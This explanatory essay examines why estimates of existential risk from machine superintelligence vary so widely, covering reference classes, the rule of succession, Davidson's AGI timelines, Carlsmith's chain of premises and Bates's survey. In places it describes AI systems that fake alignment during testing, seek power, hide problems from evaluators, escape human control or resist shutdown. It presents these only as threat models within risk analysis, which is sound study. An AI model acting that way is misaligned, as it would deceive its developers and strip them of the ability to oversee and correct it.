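# Why the expected risk from machine superintelligence is hard to assess

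## What is being assessed, and what makes it hard?

Machine superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Some researchers think that building it could end in human extinction, or could leave people alive but with no control over their future. Others think the danger is very small, and still others think no one can put a meaningful number on it. Published estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A government that believed the high estimates would have reason to restrict the technology, but would mostly have reason to leave it alone if it believed the low ones.

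In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the later history. In the 2000s only a small circle worked on the subject. Its two most prominent authors were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (at first to build a safe superintelligence), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when neural networks were already improving quickly, and more researchers and funding followed. In May 2023 prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, reprinted in the magazine Noema, that ranked the risk of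 extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026 governments had taken up the subject, and the laboratories building the most capable systems were assessing the dangers of their own products.

### Superintelligence and existential catastrophe

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), which describes an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly every domain, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A program that beats every chess player but cannot negotiate a lease does not qualify. Bostrom deliberately excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they perform worse than one person in many fields, such as holding a conversation. This exclusion makes the risk harder to estimate, because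 there have been thousands of large companies to learn from but no superintelligences in Bostrom's sense.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. One example is an asteroid strike that killed everyone. Bostrom says in *Existential Risks* that a world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible it was, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

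The risk cannot be defined as extinction alone, though that would be simpler. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern is extinction that comes too early. The definition also leaves out some of the outcomes that worry researchers most. In one scenario Burden describes, AI systems gradually take over running companies, police forces and supply chains while pursuing targets that only roughly match what people want. There is no single moment when the change becomes irreversible, and people may survive it but have little say in what happens.

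### Chance, ignorance and degrees of belief

A radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years, and on the standard view in physics, knowing more about the atom would not improve on that figure. By contrast, a coin that has been tossed and covered already shows heads or tails, so "50%" describes only the guesser's ignorance, and a look at the coin would change it to 0 or 100%. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a proposed law of nature that may look quite improbable on present evidence even though its objective chance of being true is 1.

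The risk from superintelligence seems to be mostly of the covered-coin kind. Whether people can control a system much smarter than themselves is largely a fact about engineering that nobody knows yet. Some real chance comes in as well, through wars, elections and accidents. But a person who puts the risk at 5% is mainly reporting a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. Philosophers have long explained credences through betting: someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 would regard 30 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The explanation becomes strained with extinction, since a winner could not collect. (The encyclopedia records that a man in Britain nonetheless placed a bet, during the solar eclipse of 1999, that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end.)

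Logic puts few limits on the probability a person can assign to extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance must give survival 95%, and must revise both figures by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. Orthodox Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, require nothing more. One person can therefore say 0.01% and another 50% without either making a mistake in reasoning. Narrowing that range takes evidence about the world, which people usually look for in two places.

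Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says "70%" about a hundred separate events is well calibrated if about seventy of them occur. A reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to supply a frequency. An insurer, for instance, prices a driver's policy from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. The choice of class changes the estimate. A person's chance of living to 80 depends on whether the analyst classes him as a man, a non-smoker or a philosophy professor, and he may be all three. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects credences, or degrees of belief, as well as probabilities defined as frequencies.

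### Why the size of the number matters

Expected loss is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of its loss, summed over all the outcomes. In many disciplines, this is the standard technical meaning of "risk". Analysts of accidents commonly measure the loss in deaths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes. For example, a dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure that would kill 2,000 people has an expected loss of two deaths.

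With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a 25% chance means 2 billion. Halving the risk would save 4 million expected lives in the first case and 1 billion in the second, so a measure that looks absurdly expensive at the lower probability may look like good value at the higher one.

Intuition is a poor guide to such differences. The sceptical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. By the arithmetic above, that is 1.2 billion expected deaths. The essay also notes that 1% and 0.01% both seem low to most people, although one is a hundred times the other.

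The expected 8 million deaths is a probability-weighted average, not a forecast, because extinction would kill either everyone or no one. The figure leaves out people who would otherwise have lived later. It also excludes any loss from a future in which humans survive under the permanent control of machines, even though the definition of existential catastrophe covers that future.

### The event, the date and the conditions

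The probability of AI catastrophe depends on which outcomes count as catastrophic and over what period, but people often ask for it as though it were one quantity. *ASI existential risk* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as giving "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". As quoted, his estimate could refer to extinction, a permanent loss of control or a disaster that kills millions, and it could cover ten years or a century. Someone who answers 2% to a narrower question may therefore agree with him completely.

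Changing the event being assessed can change the estimate greatly, even when the method stays the same. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used historical comparisons to derive starting estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The averages ranged from about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070, and from about 16% to 26% for AGI control over the resources that humans now hold. A reader who saw only "4%" and "26%" in two headlines would probably think two experts disagreed.

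The date matters just as much. Greaves argues from the heat death of the universe that, without a date, the probability of human extinction is 1. If, for illustration, AI had a constant 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year from 2026, the total would be about 2.4% after 24 years and about 7% after 74 years, so the same belief about the danger gives different figures for different dates. Many estimates also assume that someone builds a superintelligence. A person who sees a 50% chance of that happening by a given date, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, should report a 10% chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence built by then if the question doesn't include that assumption.

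Some disagreement remains even when the question is worded carefully. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, generalists with a record of top accuracy on short-range questions.

The hardest assumption to settle is what people will do in the meantime. A reader's comment under the essay in AI as Normal Technology illustrates this with an asteroid on course for Earth. If engineers were certain to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk as if no one acted, then ask how action would change it. The commenter doubts that this works for AI. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions,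 so rapid progress in AI with no safety work is hardly a realistic baseline.

The commenter's conclusion that probabilities are therefore useless here seems too strong. A forecaster can give the question a definite meaning by stipulating a baseline, for example that safety work keeps its present share of AI budgets, even if other forecasters would stipulate something else. But the objection does show that a bare percentage mixes a judgement about the technology with one about how people will respond to it. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) takes the risk seriously but calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept for this reason. He had heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their choices had no effect on the outcome.

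A decision about a policy depends on the difference between the probability of extinction with the policy and the probability without it. A single estimate, such as "about 8%", doesn't show whether the policy would change the risk. If a policy would lower the chance of extinction by 2100 from 10% to 6%, it would save 320 million lives in expectation.

### Exotic and understudied

Even a precise question is very hard to answer, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 if safety work continues at its present pace. There are two reasons, which people often treat as one.

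The risk from superintelligence is exotic, meaning that it has no past cases and no tested theory behind it. A risk can be rare without being exotic. Scientists can estimate how often asteroids large enough to threaten humanity hit Earth, though no one has ever observed such an impact, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and can extend the curve relating size to frequency. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI as Normal Technology contrasts this case with superintelligence, where the unknowns concern technical progress and government, for which no one has a comparable curve. It concedes that the difference is one of degree, since no past case exactly matches a future one.

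The risk is also understudied, or at least was for most of its history. A problem can be understudied without being exotic. If no toxicologist has examined a new industrial chemical, for example, nobody knows whether it is harmful, but the tests exist and someone only has to run them. *Endgame Philosophy* recounts a comparison that Bostrom made in 2013 about research on human extinction in general. A search of a large database of academic papers returned 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". The count is old, and it is crude because a paper on nuclear winter need not contain the phrase, but it gives an idea of how little organised effort lay behind the early opinions on the subject.

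When few people have looked for a problem, their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a plan for controlling a superintelligence has an even chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the search so far had only a 5% chance of finding such a flaw, finding nothing lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 49%. A search with a 95% chance of finding it would have lowered the probability to about 5%.

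Pessimistic assessments are uncertain too, because the fact that nobody has yet shown how to control a superintelligence is only limited evidence that nobody can. Nielsen warns that it is easy to confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. When he was growing up, people feared unstoppable population growth, but urbanization, birth control and better food production have since largely defused those fears.

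More study resolves the second difficulty. Researchers can find the flaws and solutions that a small field missed, and after enough searching, finding nothing becomes some evidence that there is nothing to find. Study helps less reliably with the exotic part. Researchers can build theories and test them on weaker AI systems, which did not exist in any useful form when Good was writing, but the results may not carry over to stronger systems. As Burden explains, training might produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims and pursues other ones after its release, and good behaviour in tests would not rule this out.

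Engineers usually deal with such gaps by learning from accidents. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, airbags still injured a considerable number of people, and engineers reduced the injuries by studying real crashes. People could not make such corrections after an existential catastrophe, so any uncertainty that only the catastrophe could resolve will remain when they have to decide.

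## Can past events supply a probability?

Insurers usually estimate probabilities by counting past cases. If 2,000 of the 100,000 drivers in a city crashed last year, an insurer will start with an estimate of about 2% for the next driver there. This works because there are many past cases and the next driver resembles them. AI as Normal Technology ranks forecasting problems by how close that resemblance is. Past tosses of a coin are a highly reliable guide to the odds on the next one. Estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. The right comparison is much less clear for political events, and an AI catastrophe has no past cases, only events that resemble it in some respects.

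### Extending a curve past the data

Counting past events can still help with an event that has never happened, if it is a larger version of events that have. For example, scientists extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of one large enough to threaten humanity. This is reasonable because large asteroids obey the same laws of motion as small ones, and because astronomers can count the large ones through telescopes before any of them hits. But this gives only the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there is no reliable data on whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

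titotal also tried extending a curve for terrorism. Researchers had listed over 13,000 attacks from a 50-year period and found that the deaths followed a power law. On a chart with both axes in powers of ten, the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls along a straight line. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a chance of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

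titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The trend holds over about three powers of ten, and the extension covers seven more. A very slight downward bend in the line would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller. The slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven powers of ten that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

The same exercise would work less well for AI. There have been far fewer deaths to count, and titotal expects that extrapolating from them would give a very low probability of extinction. That estimate would describe only today's AI systems. Harm from chatbots and driverless cars might tell us something about worse accidents with the same systems, but we have no equivalent of the laws of motion to connect it with a superintelligence.

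### What an empty record can show

Doctors often have to judge the risk of a complication that they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple formula, usually called the rule of three. If n patients have had an operation and none has suffered the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. After 300 operations without a death, the limit is about 1%.

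The 3 comes from finding the highest risk at which a clean record would not be surprising. If each operation carries a risk p of death, the chance of n operations without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule therefore gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that using this limit as a frequency can make some side effects look more common than they are.

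Using the upper limit of a risk as the estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a new operation has killed none of its first 50 patients, and an older one kills 4%. A hospital that used the 6% limit as its estimate for the new operation would reject it, even though the evidence so far is encouraging. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such efforts to be conservative may backfire, and recommends using all the available information instead.

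The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, gives an estimate rather than a limit. If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen on the next one. Laplace's example was the sunrise. For someone who knows nothing about astronomy and has seen the sun rise three times, the rule gives a 1 in 5 chance that it won't rise the next time. The formula assumes that, before the first trial, the unknown probability is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without it.

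Statisticians have other ways of representing ignorance, and these give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, while the Haldane prior adds nothing. From the same record of 70 trials without the event, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1.4% on the next trial, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.7% and the Haldane prior gives zero.

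The rule of three and Laplace's rule also assume that every trial carries the same risk. If companies had released 1,000 AI models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the risk from another model of the same kind below 0.3%, but it would give no upper limit for the risk from a system far more capable than any of those.

### When will human-level AI arrive?

Laplace's rule applies more naturally to forecasting when AI will match people, which would probably happen before it far surpassed them. After n failures, the rule gives a probability of k/(n + k + 1) that at least one of the next k trials will succeed. AI research by that name began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If every year since then counts as a failed attempt, there have been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

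But much of the recent progress came from large neural networks, which became the main approach after one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Someone who starts counting in 2012 has only 14 failures and gets 10/25, or 40%. Even if these two people agree about everything that has happened in AI, they disagree about which years were real attempts, and leaving out 56 years of failure more than triples the answer.

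Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), found a deeper problem with the rule. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed. The yearly version would also have given only a 1 in 65 chance that researchers would fail for 64 years in a row, as they did up to 2020.

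Davidson wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He still counted failed years, but replaced the initial 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), in the version he mostly uses. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2.

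Davidson used four reference classes to choose N. One was ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build. He listed 11 scientific and technical achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years, and tried to allow for the failures that such a list leaves out. From this class he took 1/300 as a conservative figure and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Another class was notable mathematical conjectures, where an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class had the best data, but he considered it the least informative because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like developing AGI.

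A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. A probability of 1/50 gives 12%, and 1/3000 gives 0.5%. The date of the first trial matters less at these lower starting values. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the 1/300 estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who expected a long search learns little from a few decades of failure.

Davidson also tried measuring effort by the number of researchers or the amount of computing, so that a year of rapid growth would count as more trials than a year of slow growth. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

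| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total years of research work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the most computing used to develop one system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures for computing are higher mainly because computing was getting cheaper and spending on it was rising quickly, so Davidson expected many trials before 2036. He averaged several versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about an 8% chance of AGI by then, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition and says others using the same method would get different results.

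One objection is that research does not have the same chance of success every year. It usually has to pass through several stages, and success is very unlikely until the early ones are finished. Davidson tested a model with such stages. It gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades its yearly chances were within a factor of two of his original estimates, because the number of remaining stages is unknown and the model includes the possibility that only one remains. He tried only a few such models, so this only partly answers the objection.

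### Davidson's estimate after five years

Some of Davidson's assumptions soon looked too cautious. His conservative case assumed that the largest training run would use $100 million of computing by 2036, and his aggressive case assumed $100 billion. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, although he may have included costs other than computing. In one of Davidson's central calculations, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% in the conservative case and 13% in the aggressive one.

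The version that counts calendar years has hardly changed. If the years from 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the chance for the next year falls from 1/364 to 1/370. It would have fallen by the same amount if researchers had made no progress since 2020, because the result depends only on whether anyone has built AGI, not on how close they have come. Davidson lists this as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems of the time were not nearly as capable as AGI.

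Forecasters who do look at progress have since moved the other way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now put their central estimates in the 2030s. Davidson's central figures, by contrast, give only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work, which is easier than matching any human at virtually everything. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

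These newer forecasts may be wrong too. Sarma and colleagues point out that none has yet reached its target date, so no one can check them against results. But Davidson offered his 8% as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence, and it would be a mistake to quote it in 2026 without accounting for what has happened in the last five years.

### Reference classes for the catastrophe

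A date for AGI is not a probability of catastrophe. For that, people have proposed several other comparisons, and each has a problem.

New technologies are the most reassuring class, because people have invented thousands of them and none has caused human extinction. But most were tools such as the zip or the sewing machine, which could never have done so. A class limited to technologies that might plausibly kill billions of people would contain nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and perhaps little else. With two cases and no extinction, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that the next one causes extinction. The cases in this narrower class are more relevant, but there are so few that the estimate comes mostly from the two imaginary trials that the rule adds.

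A more alarming comparison is with species that met a more capable one. The Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe. Gorillas survive, but mainly where people decide to leave them some forest, and being that dependent on another species would count as an existential catastrophe for humans. Rats and crows, however, have done very well alongside humans. The comparison is also limited because gorillas had no part in designing humans, whereas people choose which AI systems to build, and can test them before release and select for ones that do what they want. The main dispute is whether that control would last, and it can't be settled by looking at what happened to other species.

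The general record of extinctions supplies better numbers. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which would give humans about a 0.007% chance of dying out by 2100. But this figure mostly reflects natural hazards such as climate shifts and disease, and it cannot include a hazard that people have only just invented.

Industrial accidents are a closer comparison to AI in one way, because they happen inside organisations that have reasons to cut corners. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people after safety systems at the plant had failed or were out of service. Such cases are useful evidence about how companies handle dangerous equipment. They are much weaker evidence about how bad the worst AI accident could be, because a gas cloud disperses, whereas a superintelligence might resist attempts to shut it down.

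Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, reject this approach. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths are not evidence of whether people will develop a superintelligence or lose control of it. They think past cases may give qualitative insights, but not a number that could justify a policy.

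The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is more optimistic than they are about predicting unusual events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Tetlock argues that a forecaster could still have compared it to other failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI differs from such cases only in degree. If so, past cases should provide a little information about the risk of extinction from AI.

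Past events seem to supply very little information about the probability. The classes above gave figures from 0.007% to 25%, a factor of more than 3,000, and those figures are not for quite the same event. An insurer could still set a price if its estimates varied by 20%. When estimates vary by a factor of 3,000, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of class, and people will tend to choose the class that fits what they already believe about AI.

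### Why survival is weak evidence

Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years. Laplace's rule, with each year treated as a trial, gives a chance of about 0.025% that they die out by 2100. The same rule gives 51% if only the 70 years of AI research count.

The longer record of human survival is flawed as evidence because no one can observe that their own species has died out. Suppose that natural hazards had given early humans either a 1% or a 90% chance of dying out before now. Across many planets like Earth, 99 in every 100 would still have people in the first case, and only 10 in 100 in the second. In both cases, everyone alive would look back on an unbroken history of survival. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence people can collect depends on their being alive to collect it.

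Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. If people take their own existence as given, they were certain to find a record of survival whether the risk was 1% or 90%, so the record isn't evidence for either figure. Others compare survivors to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that every shot has missed. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. On this view, survival is evidence of the lower risk because it is about ten times as probable at 1% as at 90%. Someone unsure which view is right should give the record some weight, but less than the simple count suggests.

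The effect is weaker for disasters that leave witnesses. Small asteroid impacts leave people alive to record them, so the lower part of the asteroid curve is largely unaffected. Some existential catastrophes would also leave survivors. For example, if machines had taken permanent control of the world in 1990, people might still be around to notice.

Survival also proves little about superintelligence because nobody has built one. If each trial is the creation of a superintelligence, there have been no trials. The rule of three then gives no limit, because it would divide by zero. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the first superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, and also a 50% chance that it cures every disease.

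## Can the risk be calculated step by step?

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller events that have. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a study of nuclear reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and that the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100. The chance of both is 1 in 100,000 per year. Engineers can calculate this without having seen a meltdown, because pipes and pumps have failed often enough to estimate how likely each failure is.

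The figure for the pumps must be conditional, measuring how often they fail after a pipe has broken. If a broken pipe tends to flood the pump room, the pumps' ordinary failure rate is far too low an estimate. For any two events A and B, the chance of both is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. The same rule extends to a longer chain, with each step's probability conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

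### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems with the wrong objectives will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. A superintelligence with its own plans would qualify, but so would some weaker systems.

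| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
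| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith settled on 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems because he expected developers to have trouble controlling a system's objectives, but also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless the system successfully hid them. He thought smaller accidents would probably give people some warning before the damage reached $1 trillion. Even damage on that scale would be only about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control.

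Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he said his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

An increase of that size is possible without greater pessimism about controlling AI. Someone who became certain that such systems would be possible by 2070, and that people would have strong incentives to build them, would get 9.9% without changing the other four figures.

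### Long chains and long lists

The most common complaint about this method is that adding steps lowers the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to say they are 99% sure of anything about the future. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten steps gets 35% overall. If she splits each step in two and again gives 90% to each, the result falls to 12%, although she has learned nothing.

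The number of steps depends partly on how the writer chooses to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith's paper, but includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

Forecasters also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. To judge whether people would permanently lose power, a forecaster has to picture a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite strong reasons to prevent it. In that world, AI has probably turned out to be hard to control, and governments have probably responded badly. A forecaster who pictures today's world instead will give too low a probability. In the extreme case, if two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 50%, but a forecaster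 who treats them as independent will put it at 25%.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. He did not count catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI.

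Carlsmith accepted that these biases were possible, but doubted that guessing the overall probability directly would be better. A single guess can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events really do require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions.

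Listing many separate routes to catastrophe has the opposite effect. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where each p is the chance for one route. Ten routes with a 5% chance each give a total of 40%, and twenty give 64%. A writer with a good imagination can always think of another route, and few readers will insist that its probability is exactly zero.

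There are still good reasons to consider several routes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to cyberattacks, where a criminal might get into a company's network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software. A company that examined only one of these routes would underestimate its risk.

The formula for independent routes gives the wrong answer when the routes share a step. Suppose that all ten routes require an AI system to escape human control, which has a 10% chance of happening, and that each route then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route has a 5% chance overall, so the formula gives 40%. The correct answer is just under 10%, because none of the routes can work unless the system escapes. Murray and colleagues deal with this by calculating any shared step directly instead of combining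 the totals for the routes.

Ignoring what the steps have in common therefore tends to make a chain's answer too low and a list's answer too high. An analyst can check the result from one format by trying the other. If the answers are far apart, the most likely reason is that she has treated related events as independent.

### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Few people who estimate a step at 40% are sure of that number. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three are independent, the possible cases are as follows.

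| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, which a forecaster would also get by giving each step its average probability of 50% and multiplying. But in half of the cases the risk is 0.9% or lower. Most of the mean comes from the one case in eight where every step is likely.

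If the three probabilities are fully correlated, perhaps because they all depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control, then either all of them are 10% or all of them are 90%. The risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 72.9%, and the mean rises to 36.5%. Each step on its own is as uncertain as before, so a forecaster who looked at the steps one at a time would not notice the difference.

The mean is the figure to use for an expected loss. An insurer who covered 1,000 separate risks like the ones in the table would have to pay out on about 125 of them. Knowing that 500 of the customers had a risk of 0.9% or less wouldn't help the insurer without knowing which ones.

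### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

The health economist Alex Bates thought that most people concerned about AI had missed how lopsided such risks can be. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest run by the funder Future Fund, he put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a chain based on Carlsmith's. He told them to assume that someone builds AGI, and he set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

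Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of these results. Low values pull a geometric mean down much more than an ordinary (arithmetic) mean. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is the square root of their product, or 1%, while their arithmetic mean is about 5%.

He took the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of aliens. To explain it, he quoted an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average number of civilisations is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone.

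The example doesn't carry over to AI risk in the way Bates needs. The average in the example misleads because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is whether any exist. Bates's simulations produce probabilities of the catastrophe. If each simulation is an equally plausible description of the world, the arithmetic mean of these probabilities is the probability that the catastrophe happens.

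Because the simulations draw each step separately, their arithmetic mean should be close to the 18.7% that Bates started with, and he mentions a simple average of perhaps 15%. Almost all of the fall to 1.6% therefore comes from using a different kind of average. In the three-step example, the geometric mean is 2.7% whether the steps are independent or fully correlated. The actual chance of catastrophe is higher than 2.7% in both cases, and almost three times as high in the correlated case as in the independent one.

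The geometric mean is easier to justify as a way to combine different forecasters' estimates. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would hardly change if the second said one in a million. Someone who thinks the second forecaster may know something will want an average that responds to such a change. Forecasters who take this view usually use the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). However, a single extremely low estimate can then pull the group's answer close to zero.

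Even this justification fits Bates's calculation poorly. A simulated forecast may combine six people's answers into a view that none of them holds. If the aim was to combine opinions, the respondents' own overall estimates, which had an arithmetic mean of 23.2%, would have been a more natural starting point.

Mixing the answers also removes any correlation between them. Someone who expects AI to be hard to control will probably give high figures at several steps. Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem in their simulations by taking all the answers in each run from one expert.

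Bates's broader point about uncertainty is still useful, because a mean of 15% could describe either a risk that is almost certainly close to 15% or one that is probably tiny but might be enormous. Governments might reasonably prepare for these differently. In his survey, the 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave higher overall estimates than the full group. Almost all of the difference came from one step, the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity, which they put at 76%, compared with 57% for the full group. With so few respondents these figures are rough, but they suggest that research on containing such a system would do more to settle the disagreement than research on the other steps.

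### Modelling the risk from existing AI

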